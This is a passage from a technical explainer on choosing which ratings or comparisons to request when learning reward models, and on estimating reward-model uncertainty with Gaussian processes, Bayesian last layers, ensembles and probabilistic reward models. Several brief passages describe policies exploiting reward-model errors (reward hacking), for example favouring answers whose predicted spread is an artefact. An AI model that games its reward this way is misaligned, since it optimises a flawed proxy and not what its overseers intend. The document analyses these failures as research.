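where λ is the query threshold, which the developer sets. The ratio matters because one rating removes very different amounts of uncertainty depending on the expert. If σ(o) is 20 points, a rating from an expert with a σ_n of 5 reduces it to about 5. With a σ_n of 40, the same question reduces it only to 18. (The pseudocode in both papers divides by the noise variance instead of σ_n. This looks like a slip, because the result would then depend on the units of the rating scale.)

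If the nominated attempt passes, the expert rates it, the software refits the reward model, and the acquisition function nominates another attempt. If it fails, rating stops until the next round. Rating also stops if the acquisition function nominates an attempt the expert has already rated. Daniel and colleagues tried moving on to the next-best attempt in that case, but the robot arm in their simulation learned no better and needed considerably more ratings.

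On the simulated arm, performance was stable up to a λ of 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 roughly halved the number of ratings and had a moderate effect on performance. Performance started to degrade at 2, and the arm failed to learn when λ changed by an order of magnitude.

A very high threshold can prevent the first request for a rating. In the running example, latent rewards have a standard deviation of 100 before any rating and σ_n is 20, so the ratio starts at about 5. If λ were 10, the expert would never rate anything, and the policy would learn from a model that predicts zero for every grasp.

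Daniel and colleagues set λ to 3 for the real grasping trials, although the arm's performance had already dropped at 2. They say they based the choice on the simulation results, but don't explain the higher value. A λ of 3 may have suited a task in which good and bad grasps differ by many times the expert's error.

### Two versions of the ratio

Daniel and colleagues left the observation noise out of σ(o) in 2014 but included it in 2015. The table shows how this change affects the ratio in the running example as the expert rates nearly identical grasps.

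| Ratings so far | Ratio without noise (2014) | Ratio with noise (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.09 |

As a policy converges, it keeps producing near copies of attempts the expert has rated. After one rating, the 2015 ratio is 1.40, so if λ were 1.3, the software would ask about a near copy and collect two ratings of this kind of grasp. If λ were 1.5, it would collect only one. With the 2014 ratio, it would collect one for either value of λ.

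This is arithmetic on an invented example, so it may not explain the halving of ratings on the arm, and Daniel and colleagues don't explain their result this way. The 2014 ratio would also lead to fewer questions at the higher threshold, because a new grasp would have to be 0.23 length scales from a rated one instead of 0.18. Both papers report the same sweep, so we can't tell from the results which version the software used.

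The threshold λ can also be expressed in bits, since the earlier formula for the information in a rating gives log₂ of the 2015 ratio. Setting λ to 1.3 means asking for another rating only when it should convey at least 0.38 bits. The minimum rises to 0.58 bits at λ = 1.5 and 1.58 bits at λ = 3.

### Which attempt to nominate

Daniel and colleagues took their acquisition functions from Bayesian optimisation. Let f(o*) be the reward of the best attempt rated so far. The probability of improvement is the chance that a new attempt beats it by some margin ξ:

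PI(o) = Φ(M), where M = (μ(o) − f(o*) − ξ) / σ(o)

Expected improvement also counts how large the improvement might be:

EI(o) = (μ(o) − f(o*) − ξ) Φ(M) + σ(o) φ(M)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of the reward:

UCB(o) = μ(o) + c σ(o)

The multiplier c grows with the number of ratings n. The recommended value is √(2 log(n^(d/2+2) π²/3δ)), where d is the number of features and δ is a small probability chosen in advance.

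Suppose the expert has rated only grasp A, at 80, so its estimated reward is 76.9. The robot has since made three other grasps. In the table, ξ is 0 and δ is 0.1, so c is about 2.6. Each rule's choice is in bold.

| Unrated grasp | Predicted reward | PI | EI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to A (correlation 0.95) | 73 ± 36 | **0.46** | 12.7 | 169 |
| Grasp B (correlation 0.6) | 46 ± 81 | 0.35 | **19.2** | 260 |
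| Unlike A (correlation 0) | 0 ± 100 | 0.22 | 12.7 | **264** |

Probability of improvement favours the grasp most like the best one so far, because even a tiny improvement counts. The upper confidence bound favours the grasp we know least about.

On the simulated arm, final performance differed little between the rules, but the number of ratings differed a lot. Daniel and colleagues plot the counts as curves, on an axis that runs to 150 ratings, and give no exact totals. The upper confidence bound used especially many ratings. Probability of improvement used the fewest and had the lowest final performance. Daniel and colleagues chose it for the grasping trials. They also tried a portfolio method, GP-Hedge, which picks among the rules at random, favouring those whose past proposals had high predicted rewards.

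The upper confidence bound probably uses so many ratings in large part because its multiplier, c, grows. With five features, c rises from 2.6 after one rating to 5.8 after twenty. The rule therefore keeps choosing very uncertain attempts as candidates for rating, and these are the most likely to pass the λ test.

### Asking what a rating would change

All these rules can request ratings for attempts that no longer matter. The reward estimate for a strange grasp from a robot's first round may be very uncertain, but if the policy will never produce that grasp again, rating it won't help. Daniel and colleagues partly avoided this by restricting the acquisition function to the latest round. For the 2015 paper, they designed a rule called expected policy divergence (EPD), which estimates how much a rating would change the next policy. For each unrated attempt, EPD is calculated as follows.

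1. Compute π̃, the policy that the next update would produce with the current reward model.
2. Invent a rating for the attempt, add it to the data and refit the reward model.
3. Compute π*, the policy that the same update would produce with the refitted model.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the two policies, and average it over the ratings the expert might give.

In symbols,

EPD(o) = E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

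The expert rates the attempt with the highest value if that value is at least κ, a threshold set by the developer.

In the earlier example of a robot learning its thumb angle, a temperature of 40 gives the best attempt, at 50 degrees, 43 per cent of the weight in the policy update and the worst, at 10 degrees, 6 per cent. Suppose a rating could move either attempt's predicted reward up or down by 20 points without affecting the others. The average divergence between the two sets of weights is then 0.030 for the attempt at 50 degrees and 0.007 for the one at 10. With a κ of 0.02, the value used for the simulated arm, the expert would rate only the attempt at 50 degrees. The λ test, by contrast, would treat the two attempts the same if they were equally uncertain.

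Averaging over every possible rating would take too long, since each one requires a new reward model and a new policy. Daniel and colleagues instead used two hypothetical ratings, one standard deviation above and below the prediction. They left out a rating equal to the prediction because it wouldn't change any predicted reward.

They also subtracted σ_n from the standard deviation, so the invented ratings were μ(o) ± (σ(o) − σ_n). This makes familiar attempts look less worth rating than they are. After one rating of grasp A, the standard deviation including noise is 28, so the invented ratings are only 8 points from the prediction and would move the estimate by about 4 points. A real second rating would typically move it by about 14. For the less familiar grasp B, the invented ratings would move the estimate by about 60 points and a real one by about 78. The subtraction saves the expert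 from rating near copies, but the calculation no longer measures the expected effect of a rating.

The researchers chose the thresholds so that the simulated arm learned about equally well with EPD and probability of improvement. EPD needed fewer ratings overall. It triggered more requests early on, then stopped after about 400 attempts, when the policy had settled. Probability of improvement kept triggering requests because its formula doesn't account for whether the policy has stopped changing.

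They then used both rules to nominate attempts from any round and removed the requirement to stop at an already rated attempt. Probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings as before, while the number for EPD hardly changed. But probability of improvement reached its best performance sooner, so the extra ratings had some benefit.

Using both invented ratings, or only the lower one, led to the fewest questions. Using only the higher one led to more questions to reach the same performance. Using ten randomly drawn ratings also worked well but took longer to compute.

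### Swinging up a pendulum

The next test was to swing a hanging pole upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller has to swing the pole one way to build momentum and then the other way to bring it upright. In simulation, EPD performed slightly better than probability of improvement and used less than half as many ratings.

This reward was easy to learn because the model received a single feature, the pole's total distance from upright, and the programmed expert's rating was that number plus noise. A few ratings would be enough to fit a straight line, so a rule that keeps requiring more looks particularly wasteful.

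On a real robot, the researchers added a second feature, the pole's total energy, to help distinguish a useful first swing from a failed attempt to go straight up. The right amount of energy was hard to specify, but an expert watching the pole could rate the attempts. The robot learned the task in all three trials, using about eight ratings on average. In one trial it learned to swing back and forth an extra time first. The researchers didn't try another rule on the real pendulum, so only the simulation shows that EPD saved ratings.

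EPD replaces one threshold with another, κ, which the researchers set to 0.02 for the arm, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one. A developer with a new task would have to find a suitable value, and trying several uses the expert's time.

### Telling the best policies apart

Lindner and colleagues object that the rating that changes the policy most may not help find the best one. It might switch a robot between two equally good policies. Their alternative, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), selects questions whose answers would help show which of the leading policies is better.

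In one example, a robot can take only four steps and has to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Ratings of the cherry and the pear can't help the robot choose a route, so it needs only two ratings, for the apple and the corn, instead of four. A rule based on uncertainty about the reward would treat all four foods alike.

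IDRL first finds the two candidate policies, π₁ and π₂, for which the difference in expected total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain. It then chooses the question that would leave the least uncertainty about that difference. If the reward model is a Gaussian process and the rating errors are Gaussian, the remaining variance doesn't depend on the answer, so IDRL can calculate it exactly before asking.

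Suppose the reward of each food has a standard deviation of 100, the foods are unrelated and σ_n is 20. The difference between the routes then has a standard deviation of 141. Rating the cherry leaves it at 141, rating the apple lowers it to 102, and rating the corn as well lowers it to 28.

The software gets the candidate policies by repeatedly drawing a reward function from the posterior and training a policy for it. A policy therefore becomes a candidate only if it would be best under some plausible reward.

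Lindner and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of their movement. The table shows regret after 20 ratings, where regret is the shortfall in total reward compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Rule for choosing clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
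| Most uncertain rating | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Requesting ratings for the most uncertain clips was no better than choosing clips at random. The uncertain clips came from all over the corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving the policy. In the swimming task, IDRL found much better policies, though its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

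With frequent updates of the candidate policies, IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the other rules. EPD needed too much computation to run in the corridors at all. IDRL beat EPD in small grid worlds, but Lindner and colleagues' version of EPD used only an optimistic invented rating, the variant that had needed more questions in Daniel and colleagues' arm task.

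IDRL's advantage was less consistent when the reward models were neural networks and each task used 1,400 comparisons. It did better on average across eight standard simulated tasks, but worse than random choice in a few. All the answers came from programs, so these tests don't show how well the method works with a person whose standards drift.

### Why noisy cases are poor questions

A system that requests ratings where it is uncertain can easily end up requesting noisy ones. Suppose the ratings of two grasps differ in how noisy they are, and the software's model includes that difference.

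| | First grasp | Second grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the latent reward | 20 | 5 |
| Observation noise | 20 | 40 |
| Expected spread of the next rating | 28 | 40 |
| Uncertainty after one more rating | 14.1 | 4.96 |
| Information from the rating | 0.5 bits | 0.01 bits |

The second grasp has the less predictable rating, but we already know its latent reward well and would learn almost nothing from another rating. The expert's ratings of it might keep varying however many we collect, so a rule that always picks the least predictable rating would keep returning to it. The ratio of uncertainty to noise is 1 for the first grasp and 0.125 for the second, so a rule that picks the highest ratio would choose the first.

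If σ_n is the same everywhere, as in Daniel and colleagues' model, the problem disappears, because adding the same noise variance to every grasp doesn't change which is most uncertain. It returns when noise is uneven or when the expert makes comparisons. A model may give two answers an equal chance of winning because its training data contained nothing like them, or because people are split between them. More votes help in the first case but mostly confirm the split in the second.

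*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a system for language models. A fast reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. Unfamiliar pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model still decides close calls on familiar pairs, because a better judge can't remove disagreement inherent in people's preferences.

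The uncertainty score is the square root of one plus a term for model uncertainty, the same form as the 2015 ratio. The researchers scale this term differently, so the thresholds they tried, between 1.30 and 1.45, aren't comparable with λ. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of answer pairs, alongside the accuracy from sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark and share sent to the judge | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge for every pair |
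|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 24.1% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. The method still did better when given equal time. On RewardBench, sending 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and gave the 90.6 per cent in the table, while sending 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and gave 89.1 per cent.

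The benefit was smaller after training a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1 per cent with no judge. When about 18 per cent of pairs went to the judge, the win rate was 28.5 per cent with randomly chosen pairs and 29.8 per cent with uncertain ones. With fewer calls to the judge, sending random pairs did worse than using no judge.

Xu and colleagues use each verdict once and don't retrain the reward model on it, so they will have to ask the judge again when a similar pair comes up. Daniel and colleagues' robot keeps what it learns from each rating, which makes asking for one more useful.

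### Choosing comparisons for language models

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, retrain the reward model on the raters' answers. For each prompt, the software draws plausible scores from the reward model's posterior and selects the response with the highest score. It then chooses a rival response, and a setting α determines whether it picks a strong rival (α = 1) or one whose chance of winning is most uncertain (α = 0).

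The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of the human annotator. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with this stand-in on new pairs.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

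Every setting of α beat random pairs, but the evidence is thin. With random pairs, accuracy was slightly lower after 3,500 comparisons than after 1,400, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little. The largest gain came from a single run, using the setting that puts no weight on uncertain rivals. The researchers explain that exploring is less useful once the model has enough data. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the language model's answers improved.

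A wide interval isn't always a reason to ask for a comparison. Suppose the model estimates that answer A is 60 points better than B, with a standard deviation of 20, and that C is 5 points better than D, with a standard deviation of 10. The first estimate is less precise, but the model can be over 99 per cent confident that A is better than B and only 69 per cent confident that C is better than D. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore ask about pairs whose difference has a confidence interval that includes zero. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

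This suits a reward model that has to rank every pair correctly. It is less suitable when annotators are noisy and the policy matters more than the ranking, because close pairs take many votes to settle and the policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse answer. If two answers are equal, no number of votes will separate them. Zhao and Jun exclude that case from their theory by assuming that every pair has some gap.

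Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) succeeded with almost the opposite strategy in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Policies and reward models trained on these pairs matched or outperformed those trained on conventionally chosen data, with as little as a sixth of the annotations. The strategy also beat rules borrowed from the theory of repeated comparisons, including one that picks the most uncertain pair.

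Zhao and Jun want labels that settle doubtful rankings, while Melikidze and colleagues want clear examples of better and worse answers to train a model on. Label noise is also less of a problem when one answer is much better, because annotators then seldom pick the wrong one.

### When random choice is good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons carefully. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule picked the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. On four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule's win rates were not meaningfully better than those from random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

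The rule did make training safer for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained to avoid harmful answers, random pairs sometimes sharply lowered its average score on standard tests of general ability, by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current policy are already informative, so random pairs from that pool work well. This may explain the difference from Melikidze and colleagues, who drew on 30 models of very different quality and had more bad pairs to avoid. Oh and colleagues also tested only one rule, and it doesn't measure how uncertain the model is about the reward, since a prompt can have unpredictable answers because there are many good ways to respond.

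Whether slow selection is worthwhile also depends on who supplies the labels. In this experiment other models did, so waiting 20 times as long to choose a pair made little sense. An expert who has to watch a robot repeat each attempt is much more expensive, so even a slow calculation can be worthwhile if it saves a few ratings.

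## How does a large neural reward model express uncertainty?

Most rules for choosing questions need an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is. A Gaussian process provides one, but the reward models behind chatbots usually don't. Developers normally build them from a pretrained language model, which converts a prompt and answer, o, into an embedding h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A final linear layer then converts h into a reward, wᵀh. Training finds one set of weights w that fits the annotators' choices, so the model returns a single number with no indication of how different it might have been with other training data.

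The Bradley–Terry probability doesn't show how uncertain the model is about its rewards, since two answers with equal rewards each get a 50 per cent chance of being preferred whether the training data contained thousands of similar answers or none.

### Why not use a Gaussian process?

An exact Gaussian process needs a lot of computation when there are many ratings, but *gp2Scale* showed that this isn't an absolute barrier. The kernel is a harder problem because it needs a meaningful distance between two answers. We can measure such a distance between two sets of five fingertip forces, but not between the words of two answers. Distances between embeddings are more meaningful, but an embedding has far too many dimensions for a squared exponential kernel to learn much from a realistic number of ratings. The embeddings also change whenever the network trains, so the software would have to recalculate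 the whole kernel matrix each time.

Cercola and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with a neural network on a standard test function, using only comparisons between points. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000. The memory failure may be partly due to the software, since 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, and a kernel matrix of that size takes up only about 14 megabytes. In 50 dimensions, the Gaussian process wasn't feasible.

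### A Bayesian last layer

The network in that test had a Bayesian last layer, which means keeping the embeddings fixed and doing the regression only on the final weights. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ_w², and each rating is yᵢ = wᵀhᵢ plus an error of variance σ_n². Then

H = Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ / σ_n² + I / σ_w²

μ(o) = hᵀ H⁻¹ Σ hᵢyᵢ / σ_n²

σ²(o) = hᵀ H⁻¹ h

where the sums run over the rated answers and h is the embedding of the new one. Each rating adds evidence about the weights in the direction of its embedding, and adds less if the noise is large. The variance is small for an embedding in a direction that many ratings cover, and close to its prior value for one in a new direction.

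With a single feature equal to 1, a σ_w of 100, a σ_n of 20 and one rating of 80, H is 1/400 + 1/10,000 = 0.0026. The posterior mean is 76.9 and the standard deviation is 19.6, the same as for grasp A earlier. They match because a Bayesian last layer is a Gaussian process with the kernel σ_w² hᵀh′. The advantage is that H has one row per feature instead of one per rating. In Cercola and colleagues' language-model experiment, the last layer had about 512 parameters, so H had about 262,000 entries however much data they collected. The same matrix for all 70 million parameters of the network would have had about 5 × 10^15 entries.

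The variance σ²(o) measures model uncertainty, but only about the last layer's weights, and it is computed as if the embedding were right. If the network gives an accurate answer and an inaccurate one the same embedding, both will get the same reward and the same small variance.

*RewardUQ* found that Bayesian last layers did much better on embeddings from a network already trained as a reward model than on embeddings from a general-purpose language model.

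### The Laplace approximation for comparisons

Comparisons make the posterior for the weights non-Gaussian, as they did for Gaussian processes, and the Laplace approximation again fits a bell curve at its peak. Training the last layer in the usual way, with a penalty on large weights, already finds the peak. The curvature is

H = Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ + I / σ_w²

where d is the difference between the two answers' embeddings and p is the predicted probability that the first one wins. The variance of a reward is again hᵀH⁻¹h.

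The factor p(1 − p) replaces 1/σ_n². When the two answers are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25, so the comparison counts as much as a rated difference with a noise variance of 4. When p is 0.99, the equivalent noise variance is about 101, because a comparison with an obvious winner adds very little information.

*RewardUQ* leaves this factor out to save computing time, because it would have to be recomputed whenever the weights change. Every comparison then counts as 1 instead of at most 0.25, so where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are at most half as large as they would be with the factor. Multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant can correct their average, but it can't restore the difference between close comparisons and obvious ones.

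Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the rewards, so a developer who wants to know whether answer A is better than answer B should calculate the variance of the difference between their rewards, dᵀH⁻¹d. Treating the two rewards' errors as independent can greatly overstate the uncertainty in this difference, because much of the uncertainty in each reward may be about the shared level, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

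### Ensembles

A simpler method is to train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ. The average of the predictions serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models may be complete networks with different random starting points, or small heads that share one embedding. A version that needs even less compute uses one network and switches off random parts of its embedding on each run.

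The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how much the prediction depends on whatever differed between the members. It is a rough measure of model uncertainty, since the members' predictions should be close together for answers similar to many in the training data. It doesn't measure observation noise. If a thousand ratings of similar answers scatter widely around 60, every member should predict about 60, so the spread should be small even though the ratings are noisy.

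When there are few ratings, ensemble members trained on the same data can also make the same errors. Suppose the only rating of an unusual answer is 80, but its latent reward is 60. If every member fits that rating closely, they will all predict about 80. Training each member on a random resample of the data helps, because about 37 per cent of the members will then train without that rating.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions is hard to estimate from a few members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71 per cent for five. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take 201 members. If the true standard deviation is 10 and predictions are normally distributed, the estimate from five members will fall between about 3.5 and 16.7 in 95 per cent of cases.

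More members don't solve the problem of shared errors. If each member's error is a shared part with variance c² plus an independent part with variance e², then

variance of the average's error = c² + e²/K

but the spread between the members reveals only e². With a c of 10 and an e of 5, five members would show a spread of about 5 while their average was typically wrong by about 10. Suppose all the long answers in the training data happened to be accurate. The members could all learn to reward length, and then agree on a high reward for a long answer full of mistakes.

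*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately consistently did better than ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained model. It also cites earlier negative results from Gleave and Irving, who suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same pattern, in which averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. However, separate pretraining is very expensive, and it can't remove errors that come from the ratings themselves.

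Two members of an ensemble trained on comparisons may have the same reward gaps between answers but place all their rewards at different levels, which produces a large and meaningless spread. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero, and describes the penalty as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

### When the predicted spread is misleading

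A network can also have a second output that predicts the spread of the ratings, as in the models of uneven noise described earlier. This output estimates observation noise, so it can't be used to measure model uncertainty.

Suppose the embedding has three features, each 0 or 1, for factual answers, jokes and legal contracts. The training data contain 100 ratings of factual answers with a spread of 10 points, 100 ratings of jokes with a spread of 40, and no ratings of contracts. A Bayesian last layer with a σ_w of 100 provides the model uncertainty. A separate output, whose weights all start at zero, predicts the logarithm of the spread from the same features plus a constant.

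| Type of answer | Ratings in the training data | Predicted spread of ratings | Uncertainty about the latent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Joke | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Legal contract | 0 | 7 | 100 |

People disagree about jokes, so the predicted spread is wide, but the average reward is known to within a few points. The model has no data on contracts, yet its predicted spread for them is 7 points, the narrowest of the three types. That number is an accident of training, because the weight for contracts never moved from zero and the prediction comes entirely from the constant, which training adjusted to fit the other two types. If the developer had divided all the ratings by 100 before training, the same network would have predicted a spread equivalent to 34 points.

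A policy that avoided answers with a wide predicted spread would avoid jokes and write contracts.

### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained this kind of two-output network on ordinary comparisons. Their model, PURM, gives each answer's reward a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict which of two answers will be preferred, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both Gaussians. Suppose A's mean is 2 units above B's. If both standard deviations are zero, the predicted probability that A wins is 88 per cent. If the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to 78 per cent.

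Widening the spread therefore lowers the likelihood when the annotator chose A and raises it when the annotator chose B. Over many comparisons, the model learns narrow distributions for answers it ranks correctly and wide ones for those it ranks wrongly. The errors could come from inconsistent annotators or from a poor fit, and σ does not distinguish between them. The data also determine σ only weakly, because a gap of 1.24 with no spread predicts the same 78 per cent.

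Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the uncertainty. They argue that a wide distribution can still be quite certain if it lies far from all the others, so they measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²))

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they separate. An answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other answers.

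Suppose the rewards of all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary answer with a mean of 0.5 and the same spread has an overlap of 0.97, so it counts as very uncertain. An answer with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of only 0.06, so it counts as much less uncertain. The overlap measures whether an answer's reward stands out from the rest, not whether the reward is right. This is worrying because a policy gets an extraordinarily high reward when it exploits a mistake in the reward model.

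On RewardBench, the reward model chose the better answer 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a standard model and 84.8 per cent for the average of five standard models, which take five times as much compute to run.

Sun and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimate by reversing some of the training labels. It rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because a dataset with every label reversed is consistent. It was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. The spread of an ensemble's predictions showed neither pattern clearly.

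These tests are weaker evidence about σ than they appear to be. They measured a dataset's uncertainty as the average overlap between its answers' reward distributions, which rises whenever the mean rewards get closer together. When half the labels are reversed, there is nothing to learn, so the means will get closer together even if σ never changes. The same could happen with answers in an unfamiliar language.

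PURM did help in training a policy. Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty, measured by overlap, from each reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the standard reward model and 50.3 per cent for the best version of the five-member ensemble. It rose until step 960, compared with step 640 for the standard model. Subtracting σ instead of the overlap worked less well. But they tried several penalty strengths for PURM and took the ensemble's from an earlier paper, so a better-tuned ensemble might have come closer.

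### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to represent both kinds of uncertainty in one model. The reward is a sum over about a thousand factors,

reward = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

where aₖ is how strongly the answer activates factor k, and bₖ is how much that factor counts for every answer. One factor, for example, responded mostly to refusals, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. None of the numbers can be negative, and the priors push most of them toward zero.

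An answer's activations and the network's shared weights are both random variables. The researchers intend variation in the activations to represent observation noise and variation in the weights to represent model uncertainty. The network learns both distributions by variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution to approximate the posterior. Training rewards a good fit to the comparisons and penalises distributions that move far from their priors.

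Duan and colleagues multiply both penalties by 0.00001. With 40,000 training pairs, the usual formula would give a multiplier of 0.000025 for the shared weights and 1 for each answer's activations. Because the multiplier for the activations is so much smaller than this, the prior has almost no influence on how widely they vary, and there is little reason to read that variation as a measurement of the annotators' noise. The researchers report no calibration results that would show whether it is one.

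The method did improve accuracy in the experiments. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 pairs, it scored 72.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for a standard reward model and 65.2 for an ensemble of three. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, it scored 67.6 per cent and the standard model 61.1. It added about 1 per cent to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

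The model also depends less on answer length. On hard examples in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12 without any explicit instruction to ignore length. But accuracy on these examples rose only from about 34 to 36 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the gains may come from setting unhelpful factors to zero, which doesn't require a good estimate of uncertainty.

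### Checking the error bars

The predicted spread of ratings is the easiest expression of uncertainty to check. A developer can set aside some ratings and count how many fall within one and two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. If the errors are Gaussian, these should be about 68 and 95 per cent. The developer should check each kind of answer separately, because spreads that are too wide for factual answers and too narrow for jokes could still give the right overall percentages. For PURM, the developer could collect several votes on each pair and compare the predicted spread with how much the votes disagree.

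Model uncertainty is harder to check because nobody observes the latent reward. The difference between the prediction and an average of m ratings should have a variance of σ²(o) + σ_n²/m. Suppose σ_n is 20 and the true σ(o) is 10, but the model estimates σ(o) as 5. Single ratings will differ from the prediction by about 22 points, close to the 21 implied by the model's estimate, so the error in σ(o) is easy to overlook. With 25 ratings per answer, the averages will differ from the prediction by about 11 points, while the model's estimate implies about 6. A few answers with many ratings are therefore better for this check than many answers with one rating each.

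With comparisons, the usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups pairs by predicted probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and how often annotators agreed with the prediction, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose annotators agree with 70 per cent of 200 predictions made at 80 per cent, and with 60 per cent of 300 made at 60 per cent. The error is then (200 × 0.1 + 300 × 0)/500 = 0.04. An ordinary reward model can do well on this measure without any error bars. A useless model that predicts 50 per cent for every pair has an error of zero if the test includes each pair in both orders.

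*RewardUQ* therefore also checks the upper and lower bounds on each probability. It penalises an upper bound only if annotators prefer the answer more often than the bound allows, so extremely wide bounds would pass. To prevent that, it combines this check with a score that rises when the model is confident and right and falls when it is confident and wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap.

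By these measures, the Bayesian last layer scored highest of four methods in most settings, but it scored below an ensemble of small heads on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The researchers examined calibration in two representative networks, and both had calibration errors below 0.1 with every method. Larger networks gained less than expected, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Some miscalibration comes from labels that record only the winner, not the strength of the preference. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between that confidence and the predicted probability.

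Error bars can also be accurate on familiar answers but inaccurate on new ones. One test is to leave a whole topic, such as law, out of the training data and check whether the predicted uncertainty on legal questions grows as much as the errors do. A Bayesian last layer will fail this test if the network gives legal answers embeddings similar to those of training answers, and an ensemble will fail if all its members make the same mistake. During reinforcement learning, the developer also needs fresh ratings of the policy's current answers, because those answers may be very different from any in the original test set.

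## How should a policy use an uncertain reward?

Errors that average to zero can still mislead a policy, because the policy is optimized for the highest estimated reward. Suppose the latent rewards of ten grasps vary with a standard deviation of 20, and an expert with a σ_n of 20 rates each grasp once. Although the ratings are unbiased, on average the highest one will be 43.5 points above the mean, while the grasp that received it will be only 21.8 points better than the average grasp.

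The ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²) = 28.3, and the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Half the variance in the ratings is error, so typically half of the highest rating's distance above the mean is error too.

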